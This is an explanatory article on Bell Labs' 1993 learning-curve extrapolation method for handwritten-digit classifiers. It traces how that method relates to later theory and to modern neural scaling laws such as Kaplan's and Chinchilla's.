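# Bell Labs research on learning curves and its relation to neural scaling laws

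## What is a learning curve, and why did Bell Labs study it?

In machine learning, a learning curve is a graph of how often a program makes mistakes against how many examples it has learned from. Researchers use these curves to judge whether more data would help and to compare designs before training them in full. *Learning Curves*, a 1993 paper by Cortes, Jackel and three colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm, proposed a way to use results from small training sets to predict the error rate on large ones. It dealt with small networks that read handwritten digits. AI companies now use related formulas, called neural scaling laws, to plan much larger training runs.

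The programs at Bell Labs were classifiers, which take an input, such as a picture of a digit, and assign it to a class, such as "seven". A classifier contains numbers (in a neural network, the weights) that are adjusted during training until the classifier gets as many labelled examples right as it can. The training error is the share of those examples it still gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong on examples it has not seen, which is what a post office or a bank would care about.

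The training and test errors usually converge when plotted against the training set size, n. With a few dozen examples, a flexible classifier can fit nearly all of them, including their accidental patterns, so the training error is close to zero and the test error is high. As n grows, the training error rises because fitting every example gets harder, and the test error falls because the accidental patterns matter less. In the model that Cortes and colleagues used, both errors approach a common value, the asymptotic error a, which is the error the classifier would have with unlimited data. It is usually above zero because some digits are illegible to anyone, and a simple classifier may be unable to express the right rule however many examples it gets.

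One training run does not, strictly, give a point on the curve. Two different samples of 1,000 digits produce two somewhat different classifiers, so the definition takes the expected error over all the ways of choosing a training set of a given size. In practice that means training several times on different samples and averaging. (Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, which is a different graph.)

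The Bell Labs paper modelled the curve as a power law, a relation in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another:

test error = a + b/n^α

Here b sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and the exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks. Suppose the test error is 0.10 above a at 1,000 examples. If α is 1/2, quadrupling the data halves this excess, to 0.05 at 4,000 examples and 0.025 at 16,000. If α is 1, quadrupling the data cuts the excess to a quarter, leaving only about 0.006 at 16,000 examples. When both axes are logarithmic, the excess forms a straight line with slope −α, which is easy to extrapolate, while the test error itself curves as it flattens out towards a.

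### The digit readers at Holmdel

The group worked in Holmdel, New Jersey, in a department that Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel founded in 1984, the year Bell Labs reorganised after the break-up of AT&T's telephone business. In *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, Law cites a former executive who thought the break-up pushed the laboratory away from open-ended research and towards products. Reading zip codes on envelopes was a practical problem with a large customer, the US Postal Service, which supplied the images. In 1988 Howard, Jackel, John Denker and six colleagues reported a system that got 6 per cent of the digits wrong. The group put the human error rate at 2.5 per cent.

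Progress after that was steady but difficult. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, reports an error rate of 5.1 per cent for a five-layer network on a postal database with 9,709 training examples, and lists a series of new training methods that reduced it to 3.3 per cent. The group's database also grew. Muller (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a lecture that looks back on the Holmdel years, puts the original at about 300 digits. By the 1993 paper it had 60,000, half from the training set and half from the test set of a collection issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

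The database was so large that training one new network on all of it took three weeks. A designer can vary the number of layers, the connections between them and much else, so there are many possible networks to try. Training twenty of them one after another would have taken a computer more than a year.

Training every candidate on a small sample, say 10,000 digits, and keeping the best one saves computation, but it works only if the ranking stays the same as the data grow. Cortes and colleagues opened their paper with a sketch of three test error curves whose ranking changes. The design that does best at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice if the full database holds more than 15,000.

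Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose that after training on n examples, design A has a test error of 0.04 + 100/n and design B has a test error of 0.02 + 400/n. At 10,000 examples, A has the lower error, 5 per cent against 6. They tie at 15,000. At 60,000, B is down to 2.7 per cent, while A is at 4.2 and can never go below 4. One would expect curves like these from a simple design and a more elaborate one. Extra weights let a network express a finer rule, which lowers the error it can eventually reach, but it needs more examples to set them accurately. Comparisons on small samples therefore tend to favour simple designs, and a laboratory with a growing database has reason to distrust them.

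The group also used learning curves day to day to diagnose problems. Muller's rule of thumb is to get more examples or use a less flexible machine if the test error is far above the training error, and to use a more flexible machine if the two are close. Jackel explained the similar scores of several rival digit readers at Holmdel by saying that "everyone talked to Vladimir and studied the learning curves".

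"Vladimir" was Vladimir Vapnik, who wrote the 1993 paper with four others. He had developed a mathematical theory of learning in the Soviet Union with Alexey Chervonenkis, and joined Bell Labs in 1991, according to The Franklin Institute's *Vladimir Vapnik*. Corinna Cortes was the first author, and Jackel ran the group. Denker had worked on the group's digit readers from the start, and had also written with Sara Solla on a quite different theory of learning that used tools from physics. Guyon, who worked in the same group, lists Cortes, Vapnik, Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and Yoshua Bengio among its members in *Data Mining History* (2016), and remembers the place as stimulating and competitive. The paper's author list therefore included people from both schools that had theories about the shape of a learning curve.

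### Vapnik's worst-case bounds

Vapnik's theory limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. It assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source, and it needs to know nothing else about that source. For a classifier with two classes, with probability at least 1 − η,

test error < training error + √( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n )

Here h is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifier can divide into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three points in a plane but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear rule with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1.

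If we ignore the logarithm, the margin in this bound shrinks as √(h/n), so four times the data roughly halves it. If the classifier makes no mistakes on its training set, a sharper version shrinks as h/n. These are the exponents 1/2 and 1 again, and they hold for any task and any source of examples.

Because the bound is so general, its constants are large. For a linear rule on 256 inputs, the size of the bitmaps in the 1988 digit reader, h is 257. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.37 with 10,000 examples and about 0.18 with 60,000. A guarantee that the test error lies within 37 percentage points of the training error does not help an engineer choose between designs with errors of 3 and 5 per cent. Vapnik attributed the looseness to rules that are wrong about half the time, which are likely to control the bound even though nobody intends to use them. *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds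 accurate* (Bottou, 2014) still describes the theory's bounds as often very loose in practice.

A worst-case bound with loose constants can still get the shape of a learning curve right, and a 1990 experiment suggests that it sometimes does. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro trained single-layer networks with 50 inputs on two nearly identical tasks, using twenty networks at each training set size from 40 to 500. In one task the inputs were zeros and ones, and the network had to tell whether more than half of them were ones. In the other the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to tell whether their sum exceeded 25. The test error fell roughly as 1/n with real numbers, within a constant factor of a worst-case bound, but exponentially with zeros and ones, which is faster than any power law. The networks had the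 same VC dimension in both tasks, so VC dimension could not explain the difference.

### Average behaviour

The theory from physics instead predicts the average error. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules without tracking each one, because averages over enough molecules are predictable. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) treat the weights of a network in the same way. They assume that training is partly random, with a "temperature" that sets how random, and work out the typical result. They cover both rules that the network can represent perfectly and rules that it cannot, which they call unrealizable. Digit reading with a small network is unrealizable, and its asymptotic error is above zero. Within a few years, Seung was at Bell Labs in Murray Hill.

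Cortes and colleagues took from this work that, for unrealizable rules and large n, the training error should rise and the test error should fall symmetrically toward a common limit. Both should follow a power law with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. The calculations assume a network with many weights.

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Michael Kearns of Bell Labs, Seung and Naftali Tishby tried to bring the two schools together. They did not dispute that Vapnik's bounds were correct, or that they were about the best possible for someone who knows nothing about the source of the examples. But they objected that people might take the bounds for a description of real learning curves. Networks that read digits sometimes did well with fewer training examples than weights, where the bounds guarantee nothing. Physicists had also calculated curves with exponents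 other than 1/2 and 1, and curves on which the error drops suddenly at some training set size.

Haussler and colleagues traced part of the problem to a simplification in the usual proof. Suppose a finite list of candidate rules includes one correct rule. A wrong rule with error e has a (1 − e)^n chance of getting n random examples right and so not being ruled out. With 20 examples, that chance is about 12 per cent for a rule that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and about one in a million for a rule that is wrong half the time. To bound the chance that any rule with error above 10 per cent remains, the usual proof applies the 12 per cent figure to all of them. They instead sorted the rules into "shells" of equal error and used a separate rate for each shell. The learning curve then depends on the balance between how many rules a shell contains and how fast examples eliminate them. If most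 of the wrong rules are in shells with high error, they can be eliminated almost together, causing a sudden drop in the curve that no formula in h/n would show.

This explanation is convincing, but the solution has limited use. Counting the rules in each shell requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for handwritten digits, and the theory had so far covered only finite lists of rules. The paper calls a universal and tight theory of learning curves a daunting, perhaps unreasonable, goal.

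In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari's group at the University of Tokyo reached related results using statistics. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, 1992) classifies curves by whether the labels contain noise and whether the machine gives random answers. When a deterministic machine learns from clean labels, its error falls as 1/n if only one setting of its parameters is correct, and as 1/n² if a whole region of settings is. With noisy labels, the rate for a deterministic machine drops to 1/√n. The error of a machine that outputs probabilities approaches a floor above zero at rate 1/n. The exponent can therefore fall outside the range from 1/2 to 1, and it depends heavily on how clean the data are.

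For that last kind of machine Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, obtained a formula with no unknown exponent at all. They measured loss, the quantity that training minimises, which here is a penalty that grows as the machine gives less probability to the correct answer. For a machine with d parameters, at large n,

test loss = H0 + d/2n

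training loss = H0 − d/2n

H0 is the loss that remains with perfect knowledge, because the labels are partly random. For large n, the two curves lie equally far above and below H0, and the gap between them is d/n. A machine with d = 100 parameters and n = 5,000 examples therefore has a gap of 0.02. The gap does not otherwise depend on the machine's structure, provided that the machine can represent the true rule. If it cannot, an effective measure of complexity replaces d. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari used the same two curves to develop a criterion for choosing between networks, which was also the practical aim at Bell Labs.

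In 1995, Müller, Finke and colleagues used a parallel supercomputer to test how large n must be for the formula to hold, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. One network generated the labels and a second network of the same design learned from them, so the second network was certain to be capable of representing the true rule. For a network with 108 parameters, the formula predicts that loss plotted against 1/n should have a slope of 54. The simulation gave 57, but only with thousands of examples. Below about 400 examples the slope was 24, as if only part of the network were in use. In between, the loss fell faster than 1/n. For a network with 212 parameters, the formula held only above 5,000 examples, and still larger networks might need more than the 32,768 examples the computer could handle.

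Müller and colleagues, who already used the phrase "scaling laws" for learning curves, expected most practical work to fall in the middle range, where the curve is steeper than it eventually becomes. Their networks were tiny and their data artificial, so the thresholds do not carry over to digit readers. But anyone who extrapolates from medium-sized training sets can still go wrong, because a straight line fitted to the steep part of the curve will overestimate how much additional data reduces the error. Cortes and colleagues could not tell from the theory where the steep part would end for a network like theirs.

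## How did the 1993 method work, and how well did it predict?

A designer at Holmdel had a few cheap training runs and wanted to know the error on 60,000 digits. Test errors alone are a poor basis for that. The formula a + b/n^α has three unknowns, and many combinations of them can fit a short stretch of curve. Cortes and colleagues got round this by also using the training error, which costs almost nothing extra to measure. In their model it approaches the same limit from below, at the same rate:

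test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

Adding the two equations removes the part that depends on n, and subtracting them removes the limit:

test error + training error = 2a

test error − training error = 2b/n^α

When both axes are logarithmic, the sum is a horizontal line at height log(2a). The difference is a line with slope −α, and its height at n = 1 is log(2b). The procedure has four steps:

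1. Train the classifier on training sets of several intermediate sizes, and measure both errors at each size.
2. Plot the logarithms of the sum and the difference against the logarithm of n.
3. Fit the two straight lines and read off a, b and α.
4. Put these values into the formulas to get the errors at the full size of the database.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The first two rows are measurements, and the last is the prediction.

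| Training set size | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 2% | 20% | 16% |
| 4,000 | 14% | 6% | 20% | 8% |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 11% | 9% | 20% | 2% |

The sum of the test and training errors stays at 20 per cent, so a, the limit both approach, is 10 per cent. Quadrupling the data halves the difference between them, so α is 1/2. Going from 4,000 examples to 64,000 is a 16-fold increase, which divides the difference by four, to 2 points. The predicted test error is therefore 11 per cent, 1 point above the limit, and the predicted training error is 9 per cent, 1 point below it.

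The two test errors alone, 18 and 14 per cent, fit very different predictions. A power law through them would reach 8.5 per cent at 64,000 examples if a were zero, and 12.2 per cent if a were 12 per cent. The training errors rule out both curves, provided that training and test error approach their limit symmetrically.

The training error may follow a − c/n^α, with an amplitude c that differs from the test error's amplitude b. The difference between the two errors is then (b + c)/n^α, which is still a straight line on logarithmic axes and still gives α, but their plain sum changes with n. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, c × test error + b × training error, so that the terms that depend on n cancel. In practice, one looks for the weights that keep the sum constant. If the training errors in the example were 6 and 8 per cent instead of 2 and 6, the plain sum would fall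 from 24 to 22, but an average that counts the training error twice and the test error once would be 10 per cent at both sizes. The weights add one more unknown to estimate from the same few points.

Taking logarithms also causes problems. Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, a doctoral thesis on predicting learning curves, objected to the common practice of transforming errors and then fitting a line. A classifier that gets five out of five test examples right has an observed error of zero, which has no logarithm. Ordinary line fitting also assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere, but the scatter of an error rate shrinks as the rate nears zero. In the Bell Labs method, the problem was the difference between the two errors, which becomes small at large n. Mismeasuring the test error by one percentage point would matter little at the start of the example above, but would change the difference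 at 64,000 by half. Averaging over many training sets helps, but uses some of the computation the method is meant to save.

### The experiments on digits

Cortes and colleagues began with linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The one they describe in most detail had 256 inputs and had to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, which no linear rule could do perfectly on their data. They trained it on ten different training sets at each size. The sum and difference of the two errors quickly settled into straight lines, and lines fitted at sizes up to 2,560 predicted both errors well on a graph that extends to about 15,000 examples. Cortes and colleagues call the prediction excellent, but add that linear classifiers are inadequate for many practical tasks.

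The next test used a small, fully connected neural network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. With twenty training sets at each size, the sum and difference again followed straight lines from intermediate sizes onwards. This supports the model for a nonlinear network, but the paper reports no extrapolation for this network.

The group tested the method in practice on LeNet, its own digit reader. LeNet passes small filters over the whole image, and each filter produces a "feature map" that records where a particular pattern appears. The group had built a new version with more feature maps. After training on 12,000 digits, it was obvious that the new version would do better on the full database, but the group needed to know how much better to decide whether to use three weeks of computer time training it. From measurements at three training set sizes, the group predicted that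 the new network's test error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. The group then ran the full training, and the result agreed closely with the prediction.

That is a useful success, but it is a single extrapolation for a single network, and the paper reports no other attempts on large networks. Three sizes give six measurements for three unknowns, which leaves little room to notice if the model is wrong. A cruder method might also have come close, because as long as the curves behave normally, the final test error has to fall in the fairly narrow range between the last measured training error and the last measured test error. The evidence is much better for linear classifiers, for which Cortes and colleagues say the model held in all their experiments.

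More recent work has tested this kind of prediction on larger networks. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020), Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues fitted a + b/n^α to the test errors of 16 image classifiers on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Curves fitted to results at 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples per class predicted the error at 400 with a typical miss of 0.85 percentage points. Fixing the exponent at 1/2 raised the typical miss to 1.21 points.

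Hoiem and colleagues then tested how stable such fits are by simulating the experiment a hundred times for one network, each time drawing four new data points with realistic noise. The formula still extrapolated well to four times the largest training set, but the estimate of the asymptotic error varied widely. Different values of a, b and α can give nearly the same curve over the range that matters, so Hoiem and colleagues advise against comparing individual fitted parameters between classifiers. Their fits used only test errors. The Bell Labs method also used training errors, so its estimate of a should be steadier, but only if its assumption about the training error is right.

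### Harder tasks and slower learning

While fitting these lines, Cortes and colleagues noticed that the exponent fell as the asymptotic error rose, which no theory they knew of explained. They varied how closely the classifier could fit each of three tasks by penalising large weights more or less strongly. A stronger penalty makes the classifier less flexible and raises its asymptotic error. The exponent was around 0.9 when the asymptotic error was near zero, and between 0.6 and 0.7 when it was well above zero.

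On a hard task, the classifier therefore settles at a higher error and approaches it more slowly. Halving the excess error takes 2.2 times as much data with an exponent of 0.9, and 3.2 times as much with an exponent of 0.6. Someone who measures the exponent on an easy task and applies it to a hard one will expect the error to fall faster than it does.

Fitting error does not seem to be the explanation. If a fit puts a too high, the remaining excess seems to vanish too quickly, so α also comes out too high. Such errors would make a and α rise together, but in the Bell Labs results one rose as the other fell. Cortes and colleagues suspected that the cause was the network having only 256 inputs, because the theoretical calculations assume a very large network. Their results with fewer and with more inputs supported this, but they left the question open.

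In their review of the field, *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) list the Bell Labs paper as one of three studies with evidence that the asymptotic error and the exponent are related. They describe knowledge of what causes either number as sparse and mostly preliminary.

### Do other curves fit better?

A straight line on logarithmic axes shows that a power law fits, but not that it fits better than other curves, and the 1993 paper tested no others. Many researchers have since compared power laws with other curves, and Viering and Loog collected their results.

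Power laws performed best in several of these comparisons. Frey and Fisher (1999) found that a power law best described the learning curves of decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, on 12 of 14 datasets, even though their power law had no term for asymptotic error. Gu and colleagues used larger datasets, added another kind of classifier and included an asymptotic error term, and they found that the power law extrapolated best overall. Kolachina and colleagues found the same across 30 machine translation settings.

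There are also three studies in which a power law was not the best fit. In Cohn and Tesauro's experiment, the error fell exponentially when the inputs were zeros and ones. Singh (2005) tried a range of classifiers on four datasets and found that a logarithm fitted best. Singh's result is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledged. He did not test a power law with an asymptotic error, and a logarithm falls without limit, so it eventually predicts an error below zero.

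The result of Brumen and colleagues (2014) is harder to dismiss. They trained a standard decision tree program on 121 datasets, and at least one candidate formula fitted well on 86 of them. The best fit was an exponential with an asymptotic error in 64 of those cases and the matching power law in only 13. However, they scored each formula on the same points used to fit it. A formula can do well on that test and still extrapolate badly, and the purpose of the Bell Labs method was to extrapolate.

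Error can fall exponentially as training examples are added if the classes are well separated. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart, and a program gives each new item the class of its nearest training example. It can misclassify an item only if every training example came from the other class, and the chance of that halves with each added example. Learning is usually slower when classes overlap. Handwritten digits overlap somewhat, so a power law was a sensible choice for them, but it would not be for every problem.

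Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), in *LCDB 1.0*, carried out a much larger comparison, with 20 classification algorithms on 246 datasets. They found that formulas with four parameters could extrapolate significantly better than the usual power laws, exponentials and logarithms with two or three. They also ran into problems with the fitting and advise caution about the ranking. The winner, which they call MMF4, can be written as

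error = c + b(a − c)/(b + n^d)

where the letters are four fitted constants, with c as the asymptotic error. When n is large, the b in the denominator stops mattering and the formula turns into a power law with exponent d. The fourth parameter mainly changes the early part of the curve. The win for MMF4 is therefore less a defeat for the power law than a warning about fitting one to points from training sets that are too small. The runner-up, WBL4, contains an exponential and really is a different shape.

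None of these formulas fits some curves well, because those curves do not fall steadily. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves at four times as many training set sizes and found that about 14 per cent were significantly ill-behaved. In these curves, the error sometimes rose with more data or dropped suddenly after a flat stretch. The share was 27.9 per cent for multilayer perceptrons, the same broad family as the small Bell Labs network, although putting all the inputs on a common scale largely fixed the problem. On curves that rose at some point, the typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large as on curves that only fell.

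Yan and colleagues also note that, in earlier tests, choosing a classifier by extrapolating learning curves often did no better than keeping whichever was ahead at the last measured size, the naive strategy that the 1993 paper set out to replace. That strategy can fail when the curves cross, and Viering and Loog cite a comparison of two kinds of classifier in which they crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. But noise in an extrapolation can do as much harm as ignoring the crossings. The extrapolation tests mostly used ordinary tables of data and classifiers with default settings, and they fitted only the error on unseen examples, so they do not directly test the Bell Labs method of combining two curves. Viering and Loog suggest that researchers should study the gap between test and training error more, because it may behave more regularly than either error alone. Cortes and colleagues had already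 done something close to this.

In *Learning Learning Curves*, Turan, Tax and colleagues (2025) use a database of past curves instead of a fixed formula. They find curves similar to the start of a new one and use them to predict the rest. This method predicted better than fitting formulas on a collection that the team built to include unusual shapes. It needs relevant past curves, which Bell Labs did not have for a new network.

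### How faulty data limit accuracy

If half the sum of the two errors estimates a classifier's asymptotic error, then measuring the errors at a single training set size is enough to estimate it. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang soon used this in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* to study how well any classifier could do on a given set of data.

Making a classifier more flexible removes the part of the asymptotic error that arises because the classifier is too simple for the task, but not the part caused by wrong labels, bad measurements or missing information. So the researchers trained a series of increasingly flexible classifiers, averaged each one's training and test errors, and looked for the level at which this average stopped falling. That level should be the error caused by the data.

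The data came from AT&T's long-distance network. The company logged transmission errors on each path between cities in 15-minute periods, and its engineers wanted to repair failing paths before customers noticed. Each example contained 21 days of records from one path, and the task was to predict whether that path would have serious trouble in the following week. There were 16,325 examples from about 900 paths. Trouble followed in a third of the examples, so a program that always predicted "no trouble" would be wrong 33 per cent of the time.

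The classifiers barely improved on that. A linear one had a test error of 32 per cent. The best neural network, with five hidden units, reached 29 per cent, and larger networks did worse on the test set because they fitted chance patterns in the training set. The average of the training and test errors kept falling as the networks grew and levelled off at about 24 per cent with 30 hidden units. For a classifier that compares each input with stored typical cases, the average levelled off at 25 per cent. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang concluded that no learning machine would get much more than 75 per cent of these predictions right, however much data of this kind AT&T collected.

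The two kinds of classifier give similar estimates, which is encouraging, but both estimates rely on the symmetry assumption, which is least safe for very flexible classifiers. If labels were decided by coin tosses, no classifier could beat an error of 50 per cent. One that memorised nearly all its training examples would have a training error near zero and a test error of 50 per cent. Averaging the two would put the limit at about 25 per cent, half its true value. A milder form of this bias could have lowered the AT&T estimate. The 29 per cent error that a network achieved is firmer evidence, because the limit cannot be much higher than that.

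The estimate also applies only to the inputs the classifiers received. To keep these manageable, the researchers averaged the 15-minute records over whole days, which left 84 numbers per example. The detail lost in averaging may account for some of the missing accuracy.

AT&T's researchers filed a patent on the method in October 1994, and the US patent office granted it to Lucent Technologies in November 1997. *Method and Apparatus for Determining the Limit on Learning Machine Accuracy* (Cortes and Jackel, 1997) turns the procedure into a loop. The user trains a classifier on enough examples that its training error is above zero, tests it, and averages the training and test errors. The user then doubles the classifier's capacity, roughly its number of adjustable weights, and repeats the process until the average changes by less than a chosen amount. This amount is preferably 5 to 10 per cent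 of the average, or about 1 to 2.5 percentage points at an error of 25 per cent.

Requiring a training error above zero rules out complete memorisation, but not the nearly complete memorisation in the coin-toss example. The stopping rule can also mislead if the average stays level for a while and then falls again once the classifier is flexible enough to express a better rule. Cortes and Jackel mention such plateaus but set them aside as rare in practice.

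## How do modern scaling laws differ, and do they descend from this work?

The Bell Labs method predicts how a network of fixed size performs as it gets more training data. Modern scaling laws also account for changes in network size, and most include the computation used in training. Research groups at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind established them between 2017 and 2022.

### Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind

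Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched at every size for the network that did best on held-out data. This took roughly 50 years of GPU time. On the smallest subsets, some networks did no better than guessing. On larger subsets, the error followed a power law in the dataset size n, b/n^α, with no asymptotic term. Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, partly because of mislabelled examples, but none of the curves for their real tasks had done so.

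Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concentrated on one task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web, and on one kind of network, the transformer. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives the correct token a low probability. With P for the number of parameters (mostly weights), n for the number of training tokens and C for compute in petaflop-days, they found

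loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / P)^0.076 if only model size is limited

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095 if only data are limited

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 if only compute is limited

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so for a given amount of compute, C, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By that rule, a laboratory with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text.

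They also saw that their trends could not all continue. If data grow that slowly, the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03 under the second formula, but it falls as C^−0.05 under the third. The two formulas start to conflict at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

The advice on data turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute means ten times as much of each. Under that rule Kaplan's data formula has the loss falling as C^−0.0475, and the collision all but disappears. One of the DeepMind team's three methods was to fit the formula

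loss = 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/n^0.28

where 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better. According to the formula, limited data added 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size only 0.05. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.16 and 0.08.

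For a model of fixed size, the first two terms are constant and the formula becomes a + b/n^α, the Bell Labs curve. The formula has a separate term for the part of the asymptotic error that a larger model would remove. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang had tried to isolate that part in AT&T's network records, but they did not combine model size and data in one formula.

| Study | What varied | Measured by | Range of data | Decision |
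|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | Data | Error rate | Up to 60,000 digits | Whether to train a new network in full |
| Hestness and colleagues | Data, with model size adjusted to match | Error rate or loss | 100-fold to 1,000-fold for each task | How much data and hardware to buy |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Data, model size and compute | Loss | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | How to divide compute between model size and data |
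| Hoffmann and colleagues | Data, model size and compute | Loss | 5 billion to 500 billion tokens | The same, with a different answer |

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats deciding how to divide compute between model size and data as the core purpose of these laws. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than the DeepMind rule specifies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

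Researchers still disagree about why the OpenAI advice was so far off. Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the error to the OpenAI team's parameter counts, which left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model. Diogo Almeida, who was working on large models at OpenAI when it gave the advice, wrote in a 2026 essay, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, that a bug was to blame. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, the problem was that models of every size had the same budget of about 130 billion tokens and the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

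The settings Kaplan and colleagues list do work out at 131 billion tokens. Their learning rate shrank towards zero at the end of a run, when a model usually improves quickly one last time. A loss measured partway through a long run therefore overestimates the loss that a complete, shorter run would have reached. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the schedule hardly mattered, but this was for models at the end of training, where the problem does not arise. The DeepMind team had made much the same criticism in 2022, so the "bug" was not new. Both explanations may be partly right.

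Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the DeepMind formula in 2024 and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, agree better with the advice to increase both equally. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) use the curves of some small language models to predict those of related models that they have not trained. They estimate the uncertainty of the resulting law by repeating the fit many times and measuring how much the law varies.

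### Smaller exponents

The theory that Cortes and colleagues relied on gave exponents between 1/2 and 1, while Hestness and colleagues found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Small differences in the exponent, α, have large effects because halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve the removable part |
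|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory cited in 1993, upper end | 2 times |
| 1/2 | Theory cited in 1993, lower end | 4 times |
| 0.35 | Hestness and colleagues, upper end (images) | 7 times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 12 times |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues | 1,500 times |
| 0.07 | Hestness and colleagues, lower end (language) | 20,000 times |

The table exaggerates the contrast, because the rows measure different things. Kaplan's formula has no asymptotic term, so it treats all of the loss as removable. In the DeepMind formula, a very large model trained on 4 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.5, and more data could remove only a third of it. In percentage terms, the total loss therefore falls a third as fast as the removable part, which gives an exponent of about 0.09, close to Kaplan's 0.095. The two teams used different text, so the match is partly luck, but an asymptotic term can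 clearly account for a difference as large as the one in the table.

A less prominent experiment at Baidu gives the fairest comparison with Bell Labs. Hestness and colleagues trained two translation networks of fixed size on increasing amounts of data. They fitted the error rate with an asymptotic term, much as Cortes and colleagues had done, and got exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the network could grow with the data and the fit had no asymptotic term, the exponent for the same task was 0.128. The Bell Labs exponents for digits ran from about 0.6 to 0.9, so modern tasks do seem slower to learn, but by much less than a comparison with 0.07 suggests.

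Error rates and losses are also different quantities. For the same set of image classifiers and images, Hestness and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.31 for the share of wrong first guesses, 0.49 for the share of images whose correct class was missing from the top five guesses, and 0.35 for cross-entropy. Halving a language model's cross-entropy loss from 3 to 1.5 raises the typical probability it gives the correct token more than fourfold, from 5 to 22 per cent.

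Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, offers a simple model that could explain why the exponents are so small. In it, a learner masters each kind of situation the first time it comes up, so the remaining error is the combined frequency of the situations it has not yet met. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the kth most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), the error falls as a power law with exponent β/(1 + β). This exponent is 1/2 when β is 1, but only 0.09 when β is 0.1 and rare situations make up much more of the total. The explanation is plausible for language, which has many rare words and facts, but it leaves out generalisation, which is most of what neural networks are good for. Novikov also notes that other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit does not confirm this one.

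Another established result is that the best guaranteed exponent for a rule with d inputs and smoothness s is 2s/(2s + d). If s is 1, the exponent is 1/3 for four inputs and 0.07 for 26. Real images have thousands of inputs, yet networks learn from them much faster than this formula would suggest, presumably because the inputs are far from independent.

### Why the sum-and-difference step fails today

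Cortes and colleagues needed a training error that rises towards the same limit as the test error. Modern networks often do not have one.

Many large networks fit their training examples perfectly, so their training error is zero at every training set size. The sum and difference of the test and training errors then both equal the test error, and the two lines on the logarithmic plot become one. If the test error is 4 per cent at one training set size and 3 per cent at a larger one, taking half the sum gives an estimated asymptotic error of 2 per cent and then 1.5, and the estimate will keep falling as long as the test error does. Using a weighted sum does not help, because the formula for training error, a − c/n^α, can be zero at every n only if a and c are both zero, and a is the asymptotic error the method is meant to estimate.

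Large language models often see most of their training text only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the loss on it, measured before the weights change, is effectively a test loss. The difference between training and test loss is therefore close to zero and mostly noise, so its logarithm is useless. Their sum is about twice the test loss and adds no information.

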